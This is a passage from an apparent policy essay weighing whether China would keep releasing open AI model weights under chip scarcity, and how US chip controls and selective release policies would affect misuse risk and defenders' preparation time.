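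Closing the models would also worsen the chip shortage, because Chinese laboratories would have to serve the customers whom foreign cloud companies now serve. Open weights help Chinese chipmakers too, because they can tune their hardware to the models. So as long as chips are scarce, Beijing has good reasons to keep most weights open. Those reasons will weaken if Huawei can supply enough chips to serve the world from Chinese data centres. That possibility is perhaps the best argument for Hsu's forecast.

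If China stopped releasing open weights, Americans who want to deny it chips to protect third parties would lose much of their reason for doing so. Suppose again that defenders need 12 months and that denying chips lengthens China's lag from three months to six. If Chinese laboratories publish a dangerous capability with a probability of 0.9, with or without the chip controls, the controls reduce expected exposure by 2.7 months. If Beijing blocks most such releases and the probability falls to 0.1, the reduction is 0.3 months. Thieves or insiders could still leak the weights, which may be why officials discussed harsher penalties in July.

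If China restricted the release of its models, the other reasons for denying it chips would still apply, since they never depended much on whether China publishes its weights. People who mainly fear the Chinese state might worry more, because the government could keep a powerful model for its own use and outsiders could not examine it.

Chinese restrictions on releasing models would have a limited effect, because people could still download American models such as Amazon's Ergo. Hsu wants the United States to respond to such restrictions by publishing better models on a dependable schedule. This would help governments that build on open weights, but it would take away some of the time to prepare that defenders gained from Beijing's restraint.

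Beijing might also hold back only the models that would be dangerous if misused. This would deny criminals the capabilities that matter most, with little loss to schools, clinics and start-ups, so most of the case for inclusion would still hold. Such a policy may be feasible for biology but would be much harder for hacking, as Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro suggests. A strict limit on hacking ability would probably also prevent the open release of China's best coding models.
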